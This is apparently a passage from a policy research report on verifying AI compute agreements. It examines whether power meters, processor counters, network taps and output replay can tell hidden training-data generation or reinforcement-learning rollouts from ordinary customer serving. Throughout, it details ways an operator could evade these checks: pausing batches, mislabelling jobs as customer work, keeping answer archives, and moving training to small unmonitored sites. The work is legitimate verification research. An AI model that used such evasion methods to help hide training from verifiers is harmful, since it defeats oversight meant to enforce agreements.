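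For R1-Zero, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, enough for 16 training steps. The 198-hour run had 650 of these rounds, or a new set of weights about every 18 minutes. DeepSeek used the same processors for generating, scoring and training. Its software moves each model out of the processors' memory at the end of a phase to make room for the next, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The processor counters should therefore show memory emptying and refilling several times an hour, which serving customers doesn't require.

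When rollouts and training run on separate processors, the trainer has to send the new weights to the rollout processors. In FlashNext-RL, it sends them to all 24 after every step. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending that much to every server several times an hour produces network traffic very different from that of chat.

Developers are already shrinking these transfers to save time. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that, for a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 1% of the weights stored on the rollout servers changed between updates. Nearly all the weights change in the trainer's higher-precision copy, but most of the changes are lost in rounding to the servers' format. Sending only the changed values cuts the traffic about a hundredfold, which would reduce 140 gigabytes to about 1.4. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a similar system,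 which according to Gholipour and colleagues still occasionally sends a complete copy.

Repeated drops in cache reuse are another sign of reinforcement-learning rollouts. Stored prefill results are valid only for the weights that produced them, so the system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears its cache whenever new weights arrive. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes recomputing the cache after every update. Logged cached-token counts should therefore fall to zero across all requests at the same moment after each update. A service for customers might show the same drop after a restart, but not every few minutes.

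Rollout requests may look ordinary. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a rollout service whose standard servers accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's public service. The Laguna team uses a single serving system for customers, tests and rollouts, so a verifier who knows that a system serves customers can't assume that all its work is for them.

Older systems also leave a period of low processor use, because they wait for every rollout in a batch to finish before training. In one batch in EfficientRollout, 90% of the answers were complete within 16 seconds but the last took 123, so the processors were mostly idle for well over a minute. Asynchronous systems avoid this gap by continuing to generate during training, and they are also faster. Olmo 3, FlashNext-RL and Mellum2 all work this way.

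None of these signs exists when an operator samples from a fixed model. DeepSeek needed to load one checkpoint once to generate its 600,000 reasoning samples. An operator can make reinforcement learning look similar by updating the weights less often. It could generate rollouts for a week from a declared model, train on them at another site, and load the result as an ordinary new release. The longer the model goes without an update, the staler the rollouts get and the less the model learns from each one, but the operator avoids the frequent reloads that would reveal the training.

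Rollouts may also be worth taking elsewhere as a record of what the model learned. Developers normally discard them after each update, but *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates using them this way. If the claim in the title holds generally, an operator could carry the results of a reinforcement-learning run out of a monitored site as text, without moving the weights.

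### Lawful reasons to draw many answers

Customers benefit from repeated sampling too. Brown and colleagues compared the cost of fixing 300 real software bugs at 2024 prices. Five attempts per bug with a cheap DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, counting a bug as fixed if any attempt passed the tests. One attempt per bug with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 in total and fixed 26.7%. A company could sell repeated sampling as a high-effort mode that draws 64 answers to each question and shows the customer the best one.

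That mode would produce the same server load as the 64-answer example and differ only in what happens to the other 63 answers. To confirm that the product exists and how many answers it draws, a verifier could buy the service, send its own questions and look for them in the operator's log. It could then compare the number of high-effort questions that customers paid for with the number in the log. An operator could still keep the discarded answers from genuine customers and train on them.

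Model evaluations are an even closer match, because developers draw many answers to estimate a pass rate precisely. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both published the settings they used for tests and for training:

| Job | Answers per problem | Temperature | Top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first round of reinforcement learning | 16 | 1.0 | Not given |
| DeepSeek-R1, tests | Typically 4 to 64 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
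| Nemotron-Math, dataset | 8 in each of six modes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-Math, tests | 4 or 16 in each of six modes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AIMO-2, dataset | Up to 32 | 0.7 | 0.95 |

A rule that looked for 64 answers to one prompt would flag DeepSeek's tests but not its training. NVIDIA used the same temperature and top-p to generate its dataset and to run its tests, and it drew twice as many answers per problem on the smaller tests as it did for the dataset.

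The number of different problems separates testing from data generation more reliably than total output does. NVIDIA's largest test had 976 problems, while its dataset had 347,000. Developers repeat the same tests on each new model, but they need new problems to make a dataset larger and more varied. But total output can be as large for testing as for data generation. A test of 1,000 problems with 64 answers of 10,000 tokens each produces 640 million tokens, so testing 27 checkpoints this way would produce more than the 17 billion tokens estimated earlier for the selective training set.

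Research runs can be far larger. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. A group of about 10,000 agents working at once found it 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on that problem used about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens used in the whole effort, which included other problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

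The agents wrote the 130 billion tokens, nearly eight times as many as in the selective training set, in under four days. Their daily output was about five times that of all the models on Chutes. No paying customer was waiting for the answer, and the text was mathematical reasoning, the type that developers pay to generate. Any test based on volume, the absence of customers or the subject of the prompts would flag this run.

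Its structure differed from plain repeated sampling, though. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, ran code and read from a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI later gave some groups the best ideas from others. Their prompts would have grown and diverged, as a coding agent's do, while 64 independent answers to one problem share a prompt that never changes. But an operator could reproduce that structure by having agents work together on many hard problems and saving the transcripts, and might get better training text.

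The weights also changed during the run, because OpenAI was still training the model and moved the agents to a newer version when it became available. A verifier who treated any change of weights as a sign of reinforcement learning would have raised a false alarm. The frequency of weight changes is a better guide, since OpenAI mentions one update in 88 hours and R1-Zero would have had nearly 300 in the same time.

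A verifier could confirm that the Navier–Stokes run was real research, because it ended in a proof that a computer can check. The proof would not show whether the transcripts were also used as training data, and OpenAI did not say what it did with them.

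## Power measurements of batch and interactive inference

Most of the signs described so far come from the hardware owner's own logs, but a verifier can measure power with its own meter on a cable. The operator can change the reading only by changing what the processors do or by smoothing the current before it reaches the meter. A meter would help tell the two workloads apart if processors drew power differently when generating training text than when answering customers.

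### Why the draw rises and falls

Prefill, which reads the prompt, draws more power than decode, which writes the answer, because it keeps the processor's arithmetic units busier. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of a processor's maximum rated power and decode at 40–60%. On an Nvidia H100, which has a maximum of 700 watts, that is roughly 560–630 watts for prefill and 280–420 watts for decode.

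A server using continuous batching usually reads some prompts while it writes answers to others, so its power draw depends on the mix. Wilkins and colleagues found that the draw depends mostly on how many requests are active and whether that number has just gone up, which usually means the processor is reading a new prompt. When they sent an 8-billion-parameter model one request every four seconds on average, each large jump in power matched a request arriving, and drops matched requests finishing. A verifier with a good enough meter could nearly count the requests on a lightly loaded server.

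This stops working as the server fills up, because the draw levels off near the processor's limit. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, recorded the power of Nvidia A100, H100 and H200 processors ten times a second through 405 serving runs, and fitted a formula to the results. For an 8-billion-parameter model on one H200, with requests that hold about 512 tokens of context on average during decode, the formula comes to

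P(n) = 121 + 604 / (1 + e^(−z)) watts, where z = 1.47 + 0.75 ln(n/32) + 0.14 [ln(n/32)]²

and *n* is the number of requests in progress. It gives about 524 watts for 8 requests, 612 for 32 and 690 for 128, when the processor's limit is 700. Sixteen times as many requests add only about a third to the draw. Larger models get to the limit sooner. A 32-billion-parameter model on an A100 drew about 350 watts with one request in progress and 400 with 256, so a meter on that processor could barely tell one user from 256.

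Once a processor reaches its power limit, extra requests slow every answer without increasing power draw. Long prompts also push a processor to this limit. With 32 requests at a time and prompts of 2,048 tokens, an H200 stayed within a few percent of its 700-watt limit. The average prompt on Chutes was longer, although the prefix cache lets the processor skip much of it.

### The repeating pattern of a fixed batch

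A program that works through a list of prompts often keeps a fixed number of requests in progress and sends a new one whenever an old one finishes. If all the answers are the same length, requests that start together also finish together, and the server then reads a whole group of new prompts at once. The power jumps or dips at each changeover. Wang and colleagues call the time between changeovers the batch-turnover period. With 32 requests in progress and answers of 512 tokens, they measured these periods on H200 processors:

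| Model size (parameters) | One processor | Two processors | Four processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.3 s | 2.6 s | Not given |
| 14 billion | 5.2 s | 3.4 s | 2.5 s |
| 32 billion | 11.1 s | 6.5 s | 4.2 s |

The period is close to the time the server takes to finish one answer, so longer answers stretch it and faster hardware shortens it.

This pattern would help a verifier, since customers don't arrive in groups of 32 and leave together, but it depends on the answers being equally long. Wang and colleagues ensured that by having the model ignore its stop signal. In a real job the lengths vary, as SmolLM2's did, so requests finish one by one, the software admits replacements one by one, and the pattern should mostly disappear. A length cap that many answers reach might preserve some of it, but an operator who worried about that could start the requests at staggered times with almost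 no loss of output.

### Gaps between customers

The timing of requests affected power more than anything else Wang and colleagues varied. They replayed two 20-minute stretches of a public record of requests to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure service, running the same 32-billion-parameter model on the same pair of H200 processors both times.

| | Steadier stretch | Burstier stretch |
|---|---|---|
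| Requests per second | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| CV of gaps between requests | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Draw of the two processors | Near the limit throughout, with a few brief dips | Switching between about 280 and 1,100 watts, with one long stretch at the limit |
| Spread between the 5th and 95th percentiles | About 20 watts | About 1,100 watts |
| Change within one second (99th percentile) | 35 watts | 738 watts |

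Under the burstier traffic, the processors kept running out of work, so their power draw repeatedly fell to the idle level and rose again. A verifier might hope to see this pattern in interactive serving.

The steadier traffic is the difficult case because its power was almost flat, even though its arrivals were burstier than random, like those of most models on Chutes. Uneven arrivals produce uneven power only if the server is sometimes idle, and five requests a second were enough to keep it busy.

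Tests with randomly timed requests gave the same result. At up to one request every two seconds, an H200's power draw dropped to near idle between requests. These gaps disappeared and the sharp changes in power shrank about tenfold at two requests a second for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, and at four for the 8-billion-parameter model. Interactive serving can therefore be told apart from a batch job on a power meter when a model gets little traffic, but not when it gets heavy traffic.

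### What it costs to imitate light traffic

Batching saves time and energy because requests in a batch share each read of the model's weights. Wang and colleagues found that increasing the batch size from 1 request to 256 cut measured energy per output token by a factor of 17 to 72, depending on the model and processor.

An operator who disguised a data-generation job by running one request at a time would lose the savings from batching. On average across the tests, energy use was 3.9 joules per token for single requests and 0.088 with batching. For the selective training set of 17 billion tokens estimated earlier, that is about 18,000 kilowatt-hours without batching and about 420 with it, or perhaps $1,800 and $42 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Processor time costs much more than electricity. The processor costs in the table are estimated from the average time Wang and colleagues' servers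 took to finish a 512-token answer, at the $3 an hour that Hugging Face assumes for an H100.

| Requests at once | Time per answer | Tokens per second | Processor-hours for 17 billion tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5.5 s | 93 | 51,000 | $152,000 |
| 32 | About 5.5 s | 3,000 | 1,600 | $4,800 |
| 256 | 21 s | 6,200 | 760 | $2,300 |

These figures are rough because the averages mix six models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three kinds of processor. The ratio between the top and bottom rows matters most. A site with 4,000 processors would need 53 days to generate a set of 1.7 trillion tokens with one request per processor, and 19 hours with 256 requests per processor.

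Processing 32 requests at a time is an ordinary setting for a chat service. In these tests it gave answers as quickly as processing one at a time, and an operator who dropped from 256 to 32 would lose about half its output. Operators therefore don't have to accept a penalty close to 67-fold.

An operator can disguise bulk generation from a verifier who has only a power meter without using small batches. The meter measures only power, and the bursty pattern in the replay comes from a server switching between busy and idle. An operator can run 256 requests at once for half a minute, stop for half a minute, and repeat at irregular intervals. That halves the output and, with the replay's figures of 1,100 watts when busy and 280 when idle, raises the energy per token by about a quarter. The operator therefore needs about twice as many processors for the same output, as does an operator who cuts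 its batches to satisfy someone reading the scheduler log.

### Offline and online runs compared

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues ran batch and interactive inference on the same hardware at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. In the offline runs, the server received all the prompts at once, while in the online runs it received them as a stream, as a commercial service would. The researchers expected offline runs to draw close to maximum power for a short time, and online runs to vary more and draw less on average.

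The test machine had four H100 GPUs and two CPUs, with a combined maximum power of 3.52 kilowatts, and ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In the offline runs, power rose sharply at the start and then either held or declined. Runs with more prompts drew more power up to about 325 prompts, after which power levelled off at around 2.8 kilowatts, or 80% of the maximum. The runs lasted between 10 and 85 seconds, and some of the larger ones had pronounced dips in power.

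The online runs reached nearly the same power. Average power rose quickly with the request rate, to about 2.9 kilowatts at under 100 prompts a second. That test isn't a very good imitation of a live service, because it used only 1,000 prompts, which all arrive within ten seconds at 100 a second. In a more informative second test, Vercellino and colleagues held the request rate constant for three minutes, and power levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 prompts a second, with sudden drops.

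The expected difference therefore holds only while the online server has spare capacity. Once it is busy, both modes draw about 2.8 kilowatts with occasional dips, so a verifier couldn't tell from that reading which mode was running. Programming prompts and conversations also gave similar power profiles at the same request rate. These measurements come from one model on one type of server, though Wang and colleagues also found that power levels off on other models and processors.

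The same study also simulated a one-megawatt site serving customers for a year, using the daily and weekly pattern of Microsoft's traffic. When the servers were busy 40% of the time on average, the site's peak power draw was twice its average. At 80%, the peak was only 1.21 times the average, and the daily cycle had largely flattened. But at that level the site failed to process about 15% of requests, because it had too few servers to answer promptly at busy times.

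This gives a verifier a modest check. A site that serves only interactive customers on a daily cycle can't keep its power flat unless it turns customers away or makes them wait. If its power is flat and it declares no batch work, the verifier should ask what the site runs during the quiet hours. There may be an innocent explanation, such as agents that run through the night.

### Three classifiers built to find training

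Researchers interested in AI agreements have instead used power and related measurements to detect hidden training. Three studies in 2026 reported good results.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on the nine counters that Nvidia processors report once a second. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole site.

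| | Processor counters | Current probe | Site meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine processor models | 930 five-second recordings from one processor | Simulated power traces |
| Categories | Training, inference, other | Training, inference, non-AI | Training, or a site running its declared inference |
| Result without disguise | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms |
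| Training detected despite disguise | 43–87% in the hardest cases | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | As little as 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs over a day |

The three methods require different amounts of trust and access. The counters need hardware that stops the operator from faking them. The probe belongs to the verifier, but someone has to fit one to each processor and probably keep inspectors on site. A site meter needs the least access, and Kimpson and colleagues suggest that two readings a second would be enough. Theirs is the only one of the three studies whose detection rates were not measured on real hardware. They based the training half of their simulation on published measurements, but they made up the inference half and haven't checked it against real traces.

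All three methods work because updating a model's weights has physical effects. The backward pass takes extra energy. The weight update is limited by memory speed, so it appears on the current probe as a brief, deep dip. In a large run, thousands of processors alternate in sync between computing and exchanging results, about once a second, which makes the whole site's power draw rise and fall regularly. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can redistribute the energy for the backward pass but can't avoid using it without giving up the training.

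### To all three, a data-generation job is inference

A data-generation job has no backward pass, no weight update and no exchange of results between thousands of processors, so all three methods would correctly classify it as inference.

A more accurate classifier of the same kind wouldn't help. Training can be detected because the forbidden activity happens on the monitored processors. With a data-generation job, the step that matters comes later, perhaps in another building, so the operator has no extra energy use to hide.

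Rahman (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Tajdari describe their counters as "content-agnostic", meaning that the readings reflect the physical effects of a computation and give no access to the data or the model. They consider this an advantage, since a cloud company can monitor its customers without reading their work. It is also the main limitation for telling bulk data generation apart from customer serving, because the counters don't show where an answer goes.

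It is also unclear how well these classifiers recognize interactive serving. Rahman and Tajdari's collection includes 264 runs of language models producing text, but they list serving many users at once among the workloads they didn't test. Gargiulo and Kulp ran each workload continuously in a loop. The inference examples in both studies were probably closer to batch work than to a chat service with customers coming and going.

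Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a 2026 system that sorts inference workloads into families with 87–93% accuracy. It uses 24 counters for each kernel, one of the small programs that make up a processor's work. Reading those counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. A verifier could use WAVE on short samples but not for continuous monitoring. Also, a chatbot and a data-generation job that use the same model and software run the same kernels, so there is little reason to expect WAVE to put them in different families.

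The power model from Wilkins and colleagues divides a server's power draw into 8 to 12 levels, from idle to full load, and predicts the level from the number of active requests. The levels reflect how busy the server is, and both customer serving and data-generation jobs can produce any of them.

Reading prompts and writing answers might be easier to separate. In tests by Rahman and Tajdari, prefill (reading) had nearly the same balance of arithmetic and memory traffic as training, while decode (writing) was clearly limited by memory. At light load, physical readings could therefore probably distinguish a job that mostly writes, such as generating essays from one-line prompts, from one that mostly reads, such as classifying documents. Energy per token could help too. Wang and colleagues measured 0.89 joules per output token for 2,048-token prompts with 128-token answers, and 0.26 to 0.37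 for their other combinations of length. But telling reading from writing would not reliably separate bulk generation from customer serving, because reinforcement-learning rollouts, SYNTH and a chatbot that reasons at length all mostly write, while FinePhrase read about three tokens for every one it wrote.

A detector might also mistake batch inference for training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that offline batch jobs such as bulk evaluations repeat the same steps in unison and may show a training-like cycle. Their detector looks for a steady cycle that repeats 0.3 to 1.7 times a second. Several of the batch-turnover periods that Wang and colleagues measured were 3.3 seconds or less, which is short enough to fall in that range.

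One server's beat would hardly register at a site meter, however. If 1,000 servers beat out of step, their combined fluctuation is only about 32 (√1,000) times that of one server, while their combined draw is 1,000 times as large. Relative to total power, the beat is therefore about 3% as large as on a single server. It would stand out only if the operator started batches on many servers at the same instant, which a data-generation job doesn't require.

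### Whether a classifier could separate batch from interactive serving

For lightly used servers, a classifier looks feasible. A 1,100-watt spread is far larger than a 20-watt one, and readings once a second are fast enough to catch the difference. Rahman and Tajdari's software already calculates some suitable features, including the fraction of time a processor sits idle and how often it switches between busy and idle. The main change would be to watch for longer, because their classifier recognises training in 30 seconds or less, while quiet spells and daily cycles take hours or days to appear. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe is less suitable as it stands, because it doesn't register changes slower than 34 cycles a second and so can't measure the level of power draw.

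Such a classifier would detect whether a server sometimes runs out of work, which corresponds only loosely to whether the work is batch or interactive. It would label a popular chatbot as batch work because the chatbot's power draw is flat. It would label a data-generation job as interactive if the operator paused the job often enough, which would cut its output by about half. Even a correctly identified batch job could be a library's translations or a shop's product descriptions.

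Running batch work on the same processors as customer serving removes most of the signal the classifier would use. The batch work fills the gaps between customers' requests, so the processors seldom drop to idle power and bursts of requests hardly change the power reading. As at the hypothetical 1,000-server site, replacing some of that batch work with a data-generation job would leave the reading unchanged.

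Operators also have their own reasons to flatten their power draw, since rapid swings strain a site's electrical equipment and the grid. Kimpson and colleagues note that operators may install energy storage to smooth these swings. Storage between the processors and the meter would hide the gaps between customers. The verifier could place a meter between the storage and the processors, but this requires more access to the site.

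Power readings are more useful for checking the operator's request log. Wang and colleagues' formula predicts the power draw for each second from a log of when requests started and finished. Across 27 replays of real traffic, predicted and measured power had a median correlation of 0.83. If the log shows a server idle at 3 a.m. while the meter shows it drawing 1,100 watts, the operator has left something out of the log.

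The check becomes less reliable as a server gets busier. The formula predicts that an H200 with 64 requests in progress draws about 657 watts, and that 64 unlogged requests would add only about 33 watts, or 5%. The formula's typical error on tests it hadn't been fitted to was between 1.3% and 6.1%, so a verifier could easily miss the extra work. However, the hidden requests would slow down the logged ones, so the log's start and finish times would show answers taking longer than 64 requests can explain, unless the operator altered those times too. An operator can evade the check entirely by logging the data-generation job under a customer's name, because the power will then match the log.

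## What network records and replayed outputs can show

An operator who logs a data-generation job under a customer's name will pass the power check. But answers generated for a customer have to be sent to that customer, so a verifier can monitor the network cables that would carry them.

### What an encrypted connection gives away

Providers encrypt the answers they send, but encryption doesn't hide their length, because an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant. Streamed answers go out a few tokens at a time, so someone watching the connection can see the size and timing of each message, which depend on what the model is writing and how fast.

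McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether the sizes and timings of encrypted messages are enough to recognise a topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each wording 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings and tested them on wordings the classifiers hadn't seen. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, on a scale where 100% is perfect and about 50% is guessing.

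McDonald and Bar Or also projected that, if only one question in 10,000 concerned money laundering, an observer could find a fifth of those questions with no false alarms for 17 models. This projection is fragile. The published figures are consistent with a test of about 2,340 ordinary questions, so one false alarm would mean about four per 10,000. Fewer than 5% of the questions the observer flagged would then concern money laundering.

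Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify both the model and the type of prompt. They ran ten open models on their own server and sent each one 60 prompts 100 times, recording 60,000 interactions. Their classifier picked the right model out of ten 97.7% of the time and the right type of prompt out of six 76.7% of the time. The most useful clue was how the answer broke up into bursts of messages, which alone identified the model 94% of the time. Rewording the prompts cut the accuracy of model identification from 93% to 70%.

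Unlike a real observer, the one in these tests knew all the possible models and prompt types beforehand and knew where each interaction began and ended.

Neither study compared streamed answers with bulk files, so neither shows that an observer could tell customer serving from the delivery of a dataset. An undisguised bulk delivery would probably be easy to spot, though. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) put the packaging around each streamed token at about 200 bytes. A 500-token answer would therefore be sent as 500 small messages totaling about 100 kilobytes, over 10 to 26 seconds at the speeds Pouryousef and colleagues measured. The same answer is about 2 kilobytes of plain text, so a file of 100,000 such answers would be sent as one continuous transfer of about 200 megabytes.

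But this difference only shows whether output was streamed or sent as a file, and customers use both. The half-price batch services return files, and programs often request the whole answer at once. An operator can also stream its own training text to a machine it controls. For the selective set of 17 billion tokens, streaming would raise the traffic from 68 gigabytes to 3.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection carries in 45 minutes. If large batches make the model generate text too slowly to pass for a chat service, the server can store each finished answer and release it at a normal pace. Neither streaming the text nor storing it first uses extra processor time.

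Honest providers are also obscuring message sizes to protect their customers. After McDonald and Bar Or reported the leak, OpenAI and Microsoft began adding text of random length to each streamed message. In simulations, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. A verifier who relied on message sizes would therefore depend on a leak that providers are trying to close.

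### Where the answers go

Where traffic goes is a better clue than its shape. A commercial service sends answers to many outside parties, most of which receive a small share of the total. Training text has one user, so it can stay on disks beside the processors or leave in bulk for one or two places. A verifier watching every cable out of the site could count the destinations and measure how much went to each without decrypting anything. A cloud provider can already do this for its tenants, because it carries their traffic.

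The verifier could also compare the amount of text the site generates with the amount that leaves. At the hypothetical site with 1,000 servers, running at 80% of full speed, the models generate about 138 billion tokens a day. If the operator keeps 7.2 billion of them for training, about 5% of the text never leaves. That gap would be hard to detect from encrypted traffic, since a change in how the text is packaged can alter the number of bytes per token by far more than 5%. Some text would also stay on site for legitimate reasons. A service may hide a model's reasoning from the customer, or generate several answers and send only the best.

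The number of destination addresses is an unreliable guide to the number of customers. A reseller such as OpenRouter may receive answers for thousands of people at a few addresses. Large companies also route traffic through their own network hubs, so a tap at the data centre may record the company itself as the destination of nearly everything. The verifier would then need records from further along the route. An operator can also make bulk generation look like customer serving by sending one dataset to hundreds of rented addresses.

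Affiliates are harder to deal with, because a company with the same owner can open an ordinary account, buy billions of tokens and pass the text back to the provider. The answers do go to an outside party, so the verifier would have to trace them into a second company, perhaps in another country. Ownership records would reveal a subsidiary, but not a separately owned firm that agreed to help.

A company's own staff also produce a large flow of output with no outside customer when they use its models for programming, testing and research. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, produced 130 billion tokens without an outside customer. The destination test is therefore less useful for a company that develops its own models, which has more reason to generate training text, than for one that only sells access to other developers' models.

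An operator can serve real customers and keep a copy of the answers. Every destination in the network records is then a real customer, and the copy can stay inside the boundary until someone wants to train on it. Even FinePhrase's 486 billion tokens take up only about 2 terabytes as uncompressed text, which fits on one disk.

### Records that the operator can't rewrite

Watching traffic from outside works best if the operator's own records are trustworthy, and they won't be in a dispute between rival states. Several proposals therefore have the verifier collect evidence inside the data centre.

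Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They distinguish declared uses of computing from undeclared ones. For declared uses, the verifier checks that the models and outputs were produced as the operator claims and have the required properties. For undeclared uses, it looks for unexplained work in known data centres and for hidden data centres. A data-generation job can be declared under a false label, so detecting it is mostly a problem for the checks on declared uses.

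AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The organisation presents its strategy, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. To check that processors do only inference, the plan would remove the fast links between racks, limit the remaining traffic, periodically wipe memory, and replay a sample of outputs with approved models and code.

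Cankaya and colleagues describe how the tapping could work. Their device sits where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. It would be the first part of a replay check that runs roughly as follows:

1. A customer's prompt arrives, and the site's gateway removes the outer encryption. The device overwrites technical fields in which someone could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides helped to generate. It then releases the data on a fixed schedule, so that the timing can't carry a message either.
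2. The device computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short string that changes completely if the data changes, and nobody can practically work backwards from it to the data. The verifier receives only the hash. A passive splitter, which simply divides the light in the fibre, gives the operator a copy so that it can confirm nothing else was sent.
3. The device does the same with the answer on its way out. The operator keeps the full prompt and answer.
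4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching prompts and answers into a secure computing cluster, which recomputes the hashes. A record that the operator has altered fails here.
5. The cluster runs the declared model on the prompt with the recorded settings and compares the result with the recorded answer. An answer from a different model should fail here.
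6. The verifier adds up the computing that the recorded requests needed and compares it with the processors' capacity. A large gap points to hidden work.

Cankaya and colleagues' design covers the first three steps and leaves the others to separate facilities. Nobody has yet built and tested the full device.

The verifier doesn't need to replay much, because the chance of finding a false record grows with the number of random checks. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand, whether the site handles a million requests or a billion. If the operator falsified only one in ten thousand, the same chance requires ten times as many checks.

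Step 5 is difficult because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations, and a small difference can change a token. Cankaya and colleagues report that inference is already exactly repeatable on the same hardware with the same software and batch size, and that DeepSeek has released software that makes it repeatable across batch sizes, reportedly with little overhead. Until sites use such methods, the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch.

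Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this tolerance leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token. At a site with 200,000 processors running at full speed, that is at most 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Text is much more compact than weights, so at four bytes a token the same channel could carry about 108 billion tokens a day, or six times the selective training set. This is the worst case, in which the operator controls every answer the site sends. The channel would matter to an operator who wanted to generate text with a forbidden model.

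### Why a declared model passes the replay check

An operator who uses an approved model can pass off data generation as customer serving without a hidden channel. Suppose Chutes had this equipment, and 17 billion of the 2.52 trillion tokens its models wrote in a year came from a data-generation job declared as customer serving. If the job's answers were about as long as the others, about 22 of 3,200 randomly chosen records would come from it. All of them would pass, because the declared model wrote the answers, the log covered all the work and the operator altered nothing.

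Better replay would not change this result. Exact repeatability would remove the 0.1 bits per token and make it more certain that the declared model wrote the text. Researchers also hope to replace the secure cluster with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a model produced an answer without revealing the model. This would protect the operator's secrets better, but it would still prove only that the declared model wrote the text.

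The operator could instead keep the text inside the data centre, so that it never passes the device. The verifier would then have no hashes for that job and would have to rely on step 6. At the 1,000-server site, generating the 7.2 billion tokens a day takes about 4% of the processors' capacity, a gap within the typical error of Wang and colleagues' power formula. A much larger job would leave a gap that the operator had to explain, so it would be safer to declare that job as customer work.

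Cankaya and colleagues say that their device only supplies evidence, and that deciding which workloads an agreement should allow is a separate problem. Their scheme requires the operator to keep everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement demands. For Chutes, a year of customers' prompts and the model's answers would be about 150 terabytes of plain text, plus up to 500 terabytes of streaming packaging. This archive would be cheap to store, and the operator could train on it.

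An agreement could reduce this risk by having the operator encrypt the archive with a key split between the operator and the verifier, so that neither can open it alone. But the operator handles each answer before encrypting it and could keep an unencrypted copy.

### Bandwidth limits and memory wipes

A slow network link holds up training but lets text through. The table uses a hypothetical rack of 72 processors, each writing 2,000 tokens a second, behind a link that carries at most 10 megabytes a second. It shows how long the link would take to carry different kinds of data.

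| What crosses the connection | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of the rack's text, as a file | 2 GB | 3.5 minutes |
| The selective set of 17 billion tokens, as a file | 68 GB | 1.9 hours |
| One hour of the rack's text, streamed token by token | 104 GB | 2.9 hours |
| A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter | 1 TB | 28 hours |

Streaming the rack's output to chat users would take nearly three times the traffic the limit allows, unless the provider grouped or compressed the tokens. A file of training text would use about 6% of the allowance. A limit tight enough to obstruct data generation would therefore stop the chat service first.

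Memory wipes remove anything a rack has stored since the last wipe, such as partly trained weights, and the operator may then load only approved models. The method isn't ready. In one early test, provably wiping a rack took about a day and still left a large amount of storage untouched. A working version would hinder reinforcement learning, because rollouts need fresh weights every few minutes or hours, and these would have to pass through the narrow connection again after each wipe. Developers are already making these updates smaller, which weakens both the wipes and the narrow connection as safeguards.

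Either measure barely affects a job that samples from a fixed model. The job sends its text out before the wipe, reloads the same approved weights afterwards, and continues with the next prompt. It loses the time the wipe and reload take, as a customer service on the same rack would.

A related weakness came up in a public exchange about Plan A. An operator might use monitored processors for rollouts and do the training at a much smaller unmonitored site. This is more troubling when a fixed model generates the data, because the two sites don't need to keep exchanging weights. Training a 100-billion-parameter model once on the 17 billion selected tokens takes about 10²² operations. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 100 of them running at 40% of that speed would finish in about three days. A site that small would be much harder to find than one large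 enough for a full training run.

### Testing the proposed remedies

A list of approved models is the simplest addition to replay. It would block text from an unapproved model, including most checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run, and it would have forced the SYNTH team to get approval for the models it fine-tuned to write questions. It would not stop a job that used an approved model unmodified. It would also burden platforms like Chutes, where more than half of the models were private to a customer.

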